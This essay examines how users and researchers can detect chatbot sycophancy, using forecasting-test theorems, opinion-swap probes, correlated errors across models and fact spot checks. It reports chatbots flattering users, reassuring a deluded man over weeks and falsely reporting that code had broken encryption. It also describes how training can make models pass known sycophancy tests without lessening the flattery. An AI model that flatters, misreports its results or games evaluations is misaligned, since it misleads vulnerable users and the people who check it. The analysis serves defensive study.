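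This result is uncomfortable because a sensible person seems likely to check surprising answers. But Cheng and Reshidi take the user's checking as given, and in their model checking surprising answers isn't always sensible. Bold answers are more likely to come from the better source, so a user who only wants an accurate number has less reason to check them. Checking them makes sense if she has more at stake when an answer surprises her, for instance if her boss will blame her for a mistake only when she departs from the usual practice.

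The checks also come from outside the conversation. If every user had only the conversation, nobody would check, and the model would predict exaggeration instead of flattery. In this model, a single user is flattered only because the company sets one policy for everyone and other people check. Conlon and Schwardmann measured a tilt toward users in all 102 models they tested. That result fits this account, but it fits the simpler explanation that raters reward agreement equally well.

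An opinion swap would show that the answers follow her view, but part of the shift would be honest. A chatbot that rightly gives her expectation 70% of the weight should raise its answer by 5.6 kilograms when she says she expects ten kilograms instead of two.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

A user who can compare an advisor's forecasts with what happens seems much safer, since the advisor doesn't control the outcomes. The usual test is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when he announces a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability he announces.

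An easier test requires only that the forecaster's average forecast match the share of days on which it rained. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows how he can pass it without knowing anything about the weather. He starts with 50%. After that, he announces 100% whenever his forecasts have been too low on average and 0% whenever they have been too high, which amounts to predicting that tomorrow will be like today. The sum of his forecasts never differs from the number of rainy days by more than 0.5, so after 1,000 days his average is off by at most 0.05 percentage points. If rainy and dry days alternate, he passes even though he is wrong every day after the first.

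Calibration would catch him in that case, because it never rains when he announces 100%. But *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass the calibration test too, whatever the weather, if he can choose his forecasts partly at random. Without randomness he could fail, since the weather might happen to be dry whenever he announced 50% or more and wet whenever he announced less. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), journals repeatedly rejected the result, saying it "cannot be true". That paper also gives a short proof that Hart found in 1995.

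The proof uses a game between a forecaster and a rainmaker. The rainmaker decides each day's weather, perhaps by rolling dice, and remembers all the earlier forecasts. The forecaster rounds his forecasts to the nearest 10%.

1. Suppose he knew the rainmaker's plan. He could then announce the real chance of rain each day. Whenever he said 70%, the real chance would be between 65% and 75%, so over enough of those days it would rain on somewhere between 60% and 80% of them. His error would be at most about ten percentage points.
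2. So for every plan the rainmaker might have, there is a way of forecasting that does well against it.
3. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem about games with a finite number of plans. If a player has a good enough reply to every plan of his opponent's, including random ones, then he also has a single random plan that does at least that well against all of them. In matching pennies, for example, a player who knew his opponent's plan could always win at least half the time. A player who knows nothing can also win half the time, by tossing his coin.
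4. The forecaster therefore has a random plan that keeps his expected error to about ten points against every rainmaker. It works against the real weather too, and he needs no knowledge of the weather to use it.

Hart shows that 1,000 days are enough for this. The proof establishes only that a plan exists, but other researchers have since published procedures a forecaster could follow.

Harder tests have much the same weakness. Sandroni showed in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can pass a wide class of them. Olszewski and Sandroni's 2008 result covers every test that uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts actually made, and that is unlikely to fail a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. An ignorant forecaster who knows such a test in advance can be nearly certain of passing it, however long the record.

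Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, describe a way around this. The tester can demand a complete theory on the first day, including what the forecaster would predict after every possible run of weather. Under some tests that use these extra predictions, an ignorant forecaster has no strategy he can rely on to pass whatever the weather, though they don't claim that he would usually fail.

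A tester could also pick her test at random and hide her choice. A forecaster who knows the odds of each test may still be able to make failure unlikely, whatever the weather does. But no forecaster can prepare for every possible test at once, so he could fail one he didn't anticipate.

### Two forecasters are easier to test than one

Calibration is also a poor measure of knowledge. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) compares two forecasters in a place where rainy and dry days alternate. One correctly gives a 100% chance of rain before each rainy day and 0% before each dry day, and the other gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated. The paper recommends the Brier score instead, which is the average squared error of the forecasts. The first forecaster scores 0 and the second scores 0.25. A score of 0.25 doesn't prove ignorance on its own, since nobody could do better if the weather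 were as random as a coin toss. The first forecaster's score shows that better forecasts were possible.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, prove that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple comparison can identify which one. The tester starts with even odds, and each day she multiplies them by the ratio of the probabilities the two forecasters gave to that day's outcome. Suppose the chance of rain is 40% every day, and the first forecaster always announces 40% while the second always announces 30%. Each rainy day favors the first by 4 to 3, and each dry day favors the second by 7 to 6. After about 200 days, the odds will typically be 100 to 1 in favor of the first. The uninformed forecaster can avoid being identified only by announcing nearly the right probabilities on all but a limited number of days.

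Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, look at the days when the forecasters disagree. If one forecaster keeps giving a 40% chance of rain on days when the other gives 30%, at least one must fail, because it can't rain on both 40% and 30% of those days. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass, and an ignorant one will fail except in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense.

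These results require an informed forecaster in the comparison. If both forecasters are ignorant and strategic, Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test can only show which of them did better. Feinberg and Stewart's stricter test nearly always fails all but one of a group of ignorant forecasters, but it sometimes fails an informed one too. It also requires that the forecasters don't coordinate their random choices, because otherwise they could act as a single forecaster.

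### What this means for someone testing a chatbot

These theorems are about whether a forecaster knows anything, while the user wants to know whether her advisor flatters her. They also assume a long series of outcomes, and someone who asks about a quarrel may never see such a series. The more modest lesson for her is that a good score on a known test is weak evidence about an advisor if somebody has shaped the advisor to pass that test.

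Opinion swaps, in which the user asks the same question but states opposite opinions, are harder to fake than calibration. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything, but a chatbot can consistently give the same answer to opposite opinions only if it ignores them. In a fresh chat with memory off, it can't distinguish a sincere opinion from a pretended one, provided the question looks ordinary. So if it passes every such swap, it doesn't follow stated opinions, whatever the reason. It may still respond to other cues, such as how upset the user sounds, or leave out facts that nobody would want to hear.

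She can also keep her opinion out of the question. Plutarch repeats a remark by the philosopher Carneades that the sons of kings learn nothing properly except riding. Their teachers praise them and their wrestling partners let them win, but a horse throws anyone who can't ride, because it doesn't know who is a prince. Without her opinion, the chatbot is a little more like the horse, and even a flatterer that expected the test would have to guess what she wanted to hear.

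Nobody has shown that today's chatbots plan their flattery around a user's test questions. But they can learn to pass tests without planning, because developers measure sycophancy with known sets of prompts and train models to do better on them. That training may change how a chatbot responds to similar prompts without changing the rest of its behavior.

Training may also remove the signs that users rely on. In an earlier example, a user who saw no sign of flattery could be 61% sure that her advisor was honest. If training makes the sign as rare among flatterers as among honest advisors, without reducing the tilt, she learns nothing from its absence and is back at 50%.

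### Does less flattery on a test mean less flattery elsewhere?

The evidence so far is mixed. The most encouraging result is in *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), which trained models to hold their position when someone with apparent authority contradicts them. It then tested them with kinds of pressure absent from the training, such as a wrong answer planted in the question, a later expression of doubt, and flattery based on who owned the work. Sycophancy fell in the models trained from each of the five base models. This suggests that training can weaken a general tendency to agree, as well as the response to one kind of prompt.

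Other experiments use an easier test. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers trained models on multiple-choice questions in which the user said she liked a wrong answer and asked what the model thought. They measured sycophancy on new questions with the same kind of hint. A good result shows that the training carries over to new questions, but it is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a user who wants praise for her business plan.

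How well the training carries over also depends on the method. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) compared training by trial and error with training on example answers. Trial and error did 5.2% to 9.2% better on an unfamiliar set of sycophancy tests, though the models included Llama 2, which is now very old. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), one countermeasure lowered a GPT model's sycophancy rate by 5.34 percentage points on one set of questions but barely changed it on another. A different countermeasure, English Bridge, worked best in five of the six combinations of model and question set, with reductions of 18 to 34 points.

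Even a large improvement may reduce only one kind of flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses separate benchmarks for abandoning correct answers under pushback, echoing the user's opinions, and sparing the user's feelings in personal advice. A developer could greatly improve a model's score on the first without changing how it advises someone about her marriage.

Sycophancy also varies with the setting. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that current models tend to be more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Kim and Khashabi that models give way more readily when a user offers feedback in conversation than when the same kind of exchange is set up as an evaluation task. A benchmark that looks like an evaluation may therefore make a chatbot seem firmer than it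 is with a real user. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that emotional context increases sycophancy. It also notes that the standard test, in which the user states a belief and pushes for it, can miss flattery in ordinary conversation, where users often share an experience without arguing for anything. The gap Klem and Peters found between public websites and programming interfaces is another example of how setting matters.

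A user can avoid some of these gaps by making her probe as much like her real question as possible. If she is upset and wants to know whether she treated her sister badly, she can write both versions of the swap as an upset person would, in the app she normally uses. A developer is unlikely to have trained the chatbot on that exact quarrel.

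## Third point of dispute: whether outside checks are really independent

An opinion swap can't reveal a mistake that the advisor and the user share, like the one they both picked up from cheerful magazine profiles of cafés. To catch such a mistake, the user needs an external anchor, which is evidence about the advisor or the question that doesn't come through the advisor. She can ask someone else, compare notes with other users, or check the answer directly. Each of these checks is less useful if it could go wrong for the same reasons as the advisor, which may include the user herself.

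### How many sources does she need?

Suppose a doctor, a pharmacist and a chatbot all answer a long list of yes-or-no health questions. The user never learns the right answers, but she can count how often each pair agrees. If the sources' mistakes are unrelated, two sources with accuracies *p* and *q* agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$a=pq+(1-p)(1-q),\quad\text{which rearranges to}\quad 2a-1=(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

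A source's edge over guessing is 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for a source that tosses a coin and 1 for a source that is always right. The user can double the rate at which two sources agree and subtract one to get the product of their edges.

If she asks only the doctor, she has no agreement rate, so she learns nothing about accuracy. If she also asks the pharmacist and the two agree 74% of the time, she knows their edges multiply to 0.48. They could be right 90% and 80% of the time, but 98% and 75% would fit equally well.

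Now she adds the chatbot, which agrees with the doctor 66% of the time and with the pharmacist 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If she multiplies the two that involve the doctor and divides by the third, the other edges cancel and leave the square of the doctor's:

$$\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}=0.64=0.8^2.$$

An edge of 0.8 means that the doctor is right 90% of the time. The pharmacist's edge is then 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and the chatbot's is 0.32/0.8 = 0.4, so they are right 80% and 70% of the time. She has worked out how often all three are right without knowing the correct answers.

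She has to assume that the sources usually beat guessing, because sources that were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree at exactly the same rates. She also needs a lot of questions, because with only 100, an agreement rate is typically off by about five percentage points. If the pharmacist and the chatbot agreed 57 times instead of 62, she would estimate the doctor's accuracy at 102%, which is impossible.

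Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a more general method that also handles questions with more than two answers. They had in mind patient records, where observers make mistakes and nobody knows the true answer. Their method starts with a guess at the true answers, scores each observer against it, and then revises the guess by giving more weight to the observers who scored well. It repeats these steps until the estimates barely change.

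The calculation fails if the user counts herself as one of the sources and the chatbot flatters her. Suppose she is right 70% of the time, the chatbot repeats whatever she says, and the pharmacist is right 80% of the time. She and the chatbot always agree, and each agrees with the pharmacist 62% of the time. The formula then gives an accuracy of 100% for her and the chatbot but only 62% for the pharmacist, because every disagreement is counted as the pharmacist's error.

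Adding a fourth source, the doctor, would show her that something is wrong. The doctor and the pharmacist agree 74% of the time, but they would agree only about 54% of the time if she and the chatbot really were perfect, so the four sets of answers can't all be independent. She can't tell from these numbers which pair isn't independent. The chatbot may be copying her, or the doctor and the pharmacist may be repeating the same reference book. She can avoid the problem by writing down her own answers first and keeping them from the chatbot. Gentzkow and colleagues found that more sources may not help her at all if she judges each one by her own slightly biased opinions.

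### Do different chatbots make the same mistakes?

Most users who want a second opinion on a chatbot's answer will probably ask another chatbot, since it is quick and often free. But different companies' models learn from much of the same text and make many of the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, a pair gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Even unrelated models would match more often than chance because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but a user who takes a match as a sign of truth can be misled either way.

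More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model's company name also doesn't always show which other models make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

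Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what a panel of such models is worth. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

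$$\frac{9}{1+(9-1)\times0.39}\approx2.2.$$

No matter how many models with this correlation a user consulted, she would get the equivalent of at most about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli puts the figure for independent judges at about 0.02%. Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time on the main set of questions, slightly worse than a simple majority vote at 72.0%, because it counts shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy.

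The correct answer was defined as the majority opinion of 100 people, so on ambiguous sentences the models may have shared a defensible reading that most people didn't hold. But even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes. A rougher estimate for panels of ten people is four to six.

A second chatbot still helps. Suppose two honest advisors are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time if their errors are independent, and 87% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.39. That correlation removes about half of the gain from a second opinion.

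Choosing a model from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p* and *q*, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the rate is

$$pq+\rho\sqrt{p(1-p)}\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

The study tested 15 openly available models, partly by reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one such method, the correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If two models each accept 10% of false claims, choosing them from different families would lower the rate of shared mistakes from 4.2% to 3.3%, while full independence would lower it to 1%. In the actual data, the rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with this method and rose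 slightly with a second one. A user may gain more from a more accurate second source than from one that is merely different.

Correlations between pairs also may not show how often a whole group fails together. Suppose two coins are tossed, and one source is wrong when the first lands heads, another when the second does, and a third when the coins match. Any two of these sources look independent, yet all three are wrong together a quarter of the time, twice as often as three independent sources would be. If the third is instead wrong when the coins differ, the pairs look the same, but the three sources are never all wrong at once.

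Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured how often models fail together, testing 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems (5.2%), about two and a half times the rate predicted from pairwise correlations. With only 17 such problems, the exact rate is uncertain. It also overstates the danger for a user who checks whether models agree, since models that all fail may give different wrong answers, which would alert her.

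Consistent answers from one model are not much of a safeguard. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers to each question from each model tested. The models repeated some wrong answers consistently, and models from different companies shared these confident errors more often than their error rates alone would explain.

A user can catch some shared mistakes without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues presented each model with opposite claims separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, both have made a mistake. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs out of 100, and in 6 of those they also accept the true claim. The user can be sure of those six shared errors. In the other four, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so the user can't distinguish these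 errors from agreement on the truth.

### Taking the same story to a second advisor

These studies used neutral questions. If a user tells two chatbots what she thinks, they are even more likely to agree with each other, because both will tend to lean toward her. All 102 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's test leaned toward the user.

Averaging the answers won't remove this lean. Suppose chatbots from three companies estimate that a diet will take off five, six and seven kilograms, but each reports a figure halfway between its estimate and the user's guess of two. She hears 3.5, 4 and 4.5, which average four, although the original estimates average six. She is back in a closed loop, in which her belief shapes the answers and the answers shape her belief.

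The case of Allan Brooks shows how much an outside check depends on what the second advisor is told. The New York Times analyzed his whole conversation with ChatGPT in a report that also appeared in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto, spent 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025 developing what he believed was a revolutionary mathematical theory. He hadn't finished high school, and on the first night he asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional. It told him he was "not even remotely crazy." He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

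Brooks also looked for outside evidence, but most of what he found came through ChatGPT. He wanted proof, so it wrote programs that were supposed to break standard encryption, and when they made little progress it reported success anyway. He showed his best friend a screenshot, and the friend replied, "You might be onto something!" The friend's opinion was based on ChatGPT's words, so it added about as much as the opinion of a follower of Goldman's guru. Brooks wrote to security experts and government agencies, and almost nobody answered. Their silence was real outside evidence, but ChatGPT explained it away by telling him the findings were too serious for people to respond.

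Eventually Brooks asked ChatGPT whether it could all have been a hallucination. It answered, "The work is sound." He then described the theory and its supposed powers to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which he used at work. Gemini put the chance that it was all true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)." Brooks took this back to ChatGPT, which conceded after a long exchange. The concession added little evidence, since by then he had good reason to think the theory was false, and a flatterer would have agreed with that too. Fortune (2025) also describes how Gemini helped end the belief, but it credits the Times, so it isn't an independent source.

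The Times gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts from Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT and had them write the next reply. Both answered much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they came in. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed with the conversation and hadn't eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthrough and encouraged him to eat. Gemini had helped him earlier because it was given the whole story in his first message, without the weeks of agreement that had built up to it, and not because it was more honest. A new ChatGPT chat with memory off might have worked as well.

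A user who wants a second opinion should therefore ask the new source the same question without including the first answer. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on exercises with three kinds of misleading suggestion from the user. Suggesting a wrong answer lowered performance by 11% on average, and adding an invented, fallacious justification lowered it by 7%. When the justification came from another model's actual failed attempt at the exercise, performance fell by 34%. Pasting the first chatbot's argument into the second and asking whether it is right comes close to that last condition.

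### Shopping for agreement

Even independent, honest advisors can end up flattering a user who chooses among them. Suppose she is wrong about a yes-or-no question and consults such advisors, each right 80% of the time, until one agrees with her. She has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding support among the first five and an 89% chance among the first ten. If she remembers only that a competent, honest advisor agreed with her, she has learned little, because that would probably have happened whether she was right or wrong.

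She can keep asking as long as she counts every answer. If four advisors disagree with her and the fifth agrees, then starting from even odds, the odds are 4³ = 64 to 1 that she is wrong. If she ignores the first four answers, the fifth could leave her satisfied that she was right.

A user may also discard answers less deliberately, by deciding that the chatbot that disagreed with her misunderstood the question, or that the friend who did so has always been negative. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) cites earlier research in which people preferred to pick the best opinion but seldom did better than if they had averaged them all.

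In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, 348 people predicted things such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 or wanted a second date. They made a guess, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisors, each right 70% of the time, and then decided. People did better with three advisors than with one, but five were no better than three. When the advisors largely agreed, people relied on them too much, and one disagreeing advisor reduced the pressure to follow the rest. These advisors were small statistical models that were not given the person's first guess, so they couldn't flatter anyone. Unanimous agreement among chatbots that know the user's opinion deserves even less trust.

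### What other users can see

Two users with opposite opinions can compare their chats and learn what one user would learn from an opinion swap. Because both users state their real opinions, the advisor has no pretense to detect, whether by looking for signs of a test or by using what it remembers about the user. But the two users have usually also told the advisor different things about themselves, which may justify some of the difference between its answers.

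Something like this happened on a large scale in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could tell from monitoring early use, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

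Meanwhile, users had been posting their conversations. One told ChatGPT that they had diverted a trolley to save a toaster, killing three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT replied that this was a clear choice that wasn't wrong (CNN, 2025). Another said they had stopped their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, and ChatGPT told them it was proud of them. Gerken, in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, describes a user whom ChatGPT praised for getting angry at someone who had asked for directions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that ChatGPT told one person, after an hour's conversation, that they were a divine messenger from God.

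Someone with a sensible business plan might have received the same warm praise that week and had no reason to doubt it until she saw the posts. If a chatbot also praises the toaster rescue, its praise for her plan means much less. Readers could see this without knowing anything about business, because the ideas praised in the posts were so bad that anyone could judge them.

Before the release, OpenAI had a different kind of evidence from many users. It had tried the update on a small group and recorded their reactions, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks, and they seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

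Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 people that their business plans are excellent, and 900 of them click thumbs-up. The company would get much the same approval for an honest chatbot whose users had good plans. Someone who compared the 1,000 replies would notice that the chatbot had called every plan excellent. But each user in the trial, like the lone user, saw only their own conversations, and adding up their approval didn't make up for that. OpenAI had also trained the update on such clicks, which it believes weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

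Screenshots are poor evidence of how common flattery is, because people share the strangest replies. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each user had received one reply, and one reply in a million had been absurdly flattering, users would have had 500 such replies to post. A random sample of conversations would give a better estimate, but users don't have one.

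Public comparison also works best on flattery that looks ridiculous. The sycophancy researcher María Victoria Carro told CNN that users lose trust when flattery is too obvious. Neither of the fasting replies would have attracted attention online. The two users would have to find each other and read both replies closely to notice that kind of bias.

### Checking facts and finding omissions

A user who doubts an answer can look up the studies it cites, which catches an advisor that invents evidence. But an advisor that flatters the user with only real evidence would pass the same check, and the user may trust it more afterward.

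To find what an advisor left out, she needs to know what it could have included. Suppose a published review lists 20 sound studies of fasting, 8 of them favorable, and her chatbot cited four favorable ones. If it had drawn four at random from the list, the chance that all would be favorable is

$$\frac{8}{20}\times\frac{7}{19}\times\frac{6}{18}\times\frac{5}{17}\approx1.4\%.$$

So she has good reason to suspect selection. It may still be innocent, since a careful advisor would cite the best studies, and the best four could happen to be favorable. Either way, she can now get a fairer picture by reading the review or picking a few studies at random from its list.

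The list of studies has to come from someone who didn't know what she hoped to find. If she asks the chatbot for a complete list, it can leave out the same studies again. Searching for "benefits of fasting" would also skew the results toward what she hopes to find. Some of the Reddit users whom Noshin and colleagues studied checked ChatGPT against search engines and books, which would have helped only if they looked things up without the slant in their ChatGPT prompts.

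A direct test can be better than any amount of reading. Brooks couldn't follow the mathematics or judge the programs, and the mathematician Terence Tao told the Times that language models asked for code to verify something will often "just cheat". But anyone can test a claim to have broken encryption. A friend could have encrypted a sentence with ordinary software, kept the password, and asked for the sentence back. However often ChatGPT claimed success, only the correct sentence would have passed the test. The only expert who replied to Brooks, a mathematician at a US federal agency, similarly asked for proof that the attacks worked.

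### Outcomes that arrive in time

Outcomes eventually show whether a lot of advice was good, and they don't depend on how the advisor worded it. They help the user only if they come while she can still change course, or if she will face enough similar questions for the early outcomes to help her with later decisions.

Suppose a user wants to know whether her advisor is honest and right 80% of the time, or just repeats her own opinions, which are right half the time. Each correct answer favors the honest advisor by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each wrong one favors the flatterer by a factor of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. She typically needs about a dozen outcomes to reach odds of ten to one either way. An ignorant advisor would have the same record as the flatterer, but she shouldn't rely on either.

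A user who asks about recipes, computer problems or tomorrow's weather could see how a dozen answers turned out within a couple of weeks. Stock tips take longer, and she would need hundreds of them, because luck affects them so much that even a good advisor may be right only slightly more than half the time. Few people make decisions like opening a café often enough to judge an advisor by the results. If an advisor tells someone to be proud of stopping their medication, the outcome that shows the advice was bad may be a relapse.

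Large decisions often contain smaller questions that can be answered sooner. Before signing a lease, the future café owner can count passersby outside the building for a few lunch hours, or sell coffee from a stall for a month. If her advisor predicted 200 customers a day and she gets 40, she learns that the prediction was wrong before she has spent much money. She should write the prediction down beforehand, because afterward both she and a flattering advisor will find it easy to explain away the low number.

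Advice about a quarrel is harder to check. If a user apologizes to her sister and they make up, she still doesn't know whether she was in the wrong or what would have happened if she had said nothing. But she can ask for her sister's side of the quarrel. Even an honest advisor couldn't have supplied that, because the chatbot has only the user's account.

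## Tools that would bring outside evidence to the user

Few people will reword every question, look up a second source and write down each prediction before acting on it. Software could do much of this work, and researchers have already tried some of the pieces. To see what each would contribute, suppose the future café owner gives a chatbot her business plan and adds that she feels sure about it. The plan assumes 200 customers a day. The chatbot calls it excellent and puts the café's chance of lasting three years at 75%. (All the figures in her story are invented.)

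| Tool | Evidence it adds | Flattery it catches | What it misses | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic reruns with her view reversed or removed | How far the answer depends on her view | Answers that follow a stated opinion | Mistakes the model makes whatever she says | Researchers use it; users can do it by hand |
| Neutral rewriting of her question | An answer given without her view | Prevents the same kind, but doesn't reveal it | Slanted facts left in the question | A short prompt is enough |
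| Panel of other models and people | Other opinions | Flattery by one advisor | Errors the whole panel shares | Users do it by hand |
| Random checks of claims | Whether claims she wouldn't have doubted are true | False claims that fit her view | Omissions | Users can do it by hand |
| Log of advice and outcomes | What happened afterward | Flattery that spoils predictions | Questions with no clear outcome | A spreadsheet is enough |
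| Pooled comparisons and public audits | How the model answers other people | Slight tilts, and praise that everyone gets | Whether her own answer is wrong | Researchers publish audits |
| Monitors of internal activity | What happens inside the model as it answers | Perhaps flattery that the words don't reveal | Unknown, since their reliability is limited | Anthropic runs some in production |

### Taking her opinion out of the question

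The easiest remedy is for the user to keep her opinion from the chatbot. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured how much this helps. They had a language model write 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turn each question into ten messages that asserted an answer. Some stated the claim flatly, some began with "I believe" or "I am convinced", and others attributed the opinion to "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every message ten times. Two models scored each reply from 0 to 15 for signs such as flattery and excessive agreement.

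Dubois and colleagues found that replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. Scores also rose as the user sounded more certain.

They then tried three ways of treating the assertions. The first was an instruction to the model not to be sycophantic. The second was an instruction to restate the message as a question and answer that. In the third, a separate model rewrote the message as a question and passed on only the question. They estimated that if half of the untreated replies scored above some mark, 35% would score above it with the plain instruction, 27% if the model did its own rewriting, and 16% if a separate model did it. The order makes sense, because only the third method kept the user's opinion out of the answering model's input.

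These figures probably overstate the method's benefit a little. A reply can't agree too much with an opinion that nobody has stated, so the scoring favors questions. Scores were also low, with a median of 1, and the trial used short, artificial messages with no follow-up. Nobody checked whether rewriting made the answers more accurate. Still, a user can get most of the benefit today by asking one chat to turn her message into a neutral question and pasting the result into another chat.

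Changing "I" to a third person did much less. *When Truth Is Overridden*, a 2025 study of first- and third-person prompts, found that models agree more with "I believe" than with "they believe". In the trial by Dubois and colleagues, having models change "I believe" to "the user believes" would have reduced the share of replies above the same mark only from 50% to 44%, compared with 33% for the plain instruction. Because "the user" is still the person asking, the trial provides little evidence about a user who presents her plan as a stranger's, which hides that she has any stake in it.

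Plain instructions have had mixed results in other tests too. In Naveed and Fain's test, telling GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first made it agree with users less often. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far six models' agreement shifted when a prompt's wording favored one position or its opposite. Telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced the shift moderately and sometimes backfired. But telling them to consider what they would have answered if the prompt had suggested the opposite cut sycophancy to near zero, without making them ignore real evidence.

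That instruction amounts to an opinion swap within a single reply. It may give the café owner a better answer, but she sees only the result, so she can't tell whether the first answer was flattery. Neutral rewriting has the same problem. If the chatbot's estimate for her café falls from 75% to 60% once a program removes her opinion, she has to see both numbers to learn that her opinion added 15 points.

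A rerun tool would send her plan in three fresh chats with memory off, once in her own words, once with no opinion, and once with a doubtful one. If the estimates were 75%, 60% and 48%, she would know that the chatbot's estimate changes with the opinion in the message. She would also have a more useful figure, the 60% given when no opinion was included, than the one she started with.

Automation would help mostly by running more chats than a person could. Telling the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini from its accuracy-first version took about 280 quarrels, or 560 chats, which is far too much for a person to type but which a program could finish in an evening. The program could use stock questions for this and save the user's own for the final comparison. Most of the necessary methods exist, and Atwell and colleagues announced that they would release the code for their three-way comparison.

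Reruns can't reveal an error that appears in every version of the prompt. All three of the café owner's prompts contain her figure of 200 customers a day. If that figure is wrong, even the 60% is too high.

### Second opinions, spot checks and records

A panel might catch the mistake. Suppose a tool sends the neutral version of the plan to two other chatbots, which give the café a 62% and a 55% chance, and to a woman who has run a café for ten years, who gives it 20%. The average of all four estimates is 49%, but a tool that reported only the average would leave out the panel's most useful finding, which is that the experienced owner expects a side street to bring in 90 customers a day, not 200. The tool should therefore show where the members disagree and why.

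Some Reddit users in the sample collected by Noshin and colleagues already consult something like a panel. They found that Claude or Gemini criticized things ChatGPT had praised, and one advised always checking at least three independent sources. Three chatbots are unlikely to be independent, since different companies' models share many of their errors. In this example the person adds more than either extra chatbot, but is harder to find and may expect to be paid.

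Spot checks work on the reply itself. The chatbot's answer to the café owner contains 30 factual claims, of which three are false. One of the false ones is that a café of this size typically serves about 200 customers a day. She would never think to check that, because it matches her plan. If a program picks five of the 30 claims at random and looks them up, the chance that it finds at least one false claim is

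$$1-\frac{27}{30}\times\frac{26}{29}\times\frac{25}{28}\times\frac{24}{27}\times\frac{23}{26}\approx43\%.$$

That protects her poorly against a single reply. But over ten replies with the same share of false claims, the chance of finding at least one false claim rises to 99.7%, so random checks are good at revealing what kind of advisor she has. They also remove the incentive to flatter that Cheng and Reshidi found when users mostly check what surprises them.

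A factual flatterer would pass all of these checks. To catch it, the program would need to compare the reply with an independent list, such as common reasons cafés close. If rent is on the list and the reply never mentions it, the user can spot the omission without having to think of rent herself.

Records of conversations are useful because people remember advisors badly. OpenAI withdrew an April update to GPT-4o for sycophancy, but one user in Noshin and colleagues' sample remembered the April release as objective and complained that versions after May agreed with everything. The user may have been thinking of another version, which is hard to check without saved conversations.

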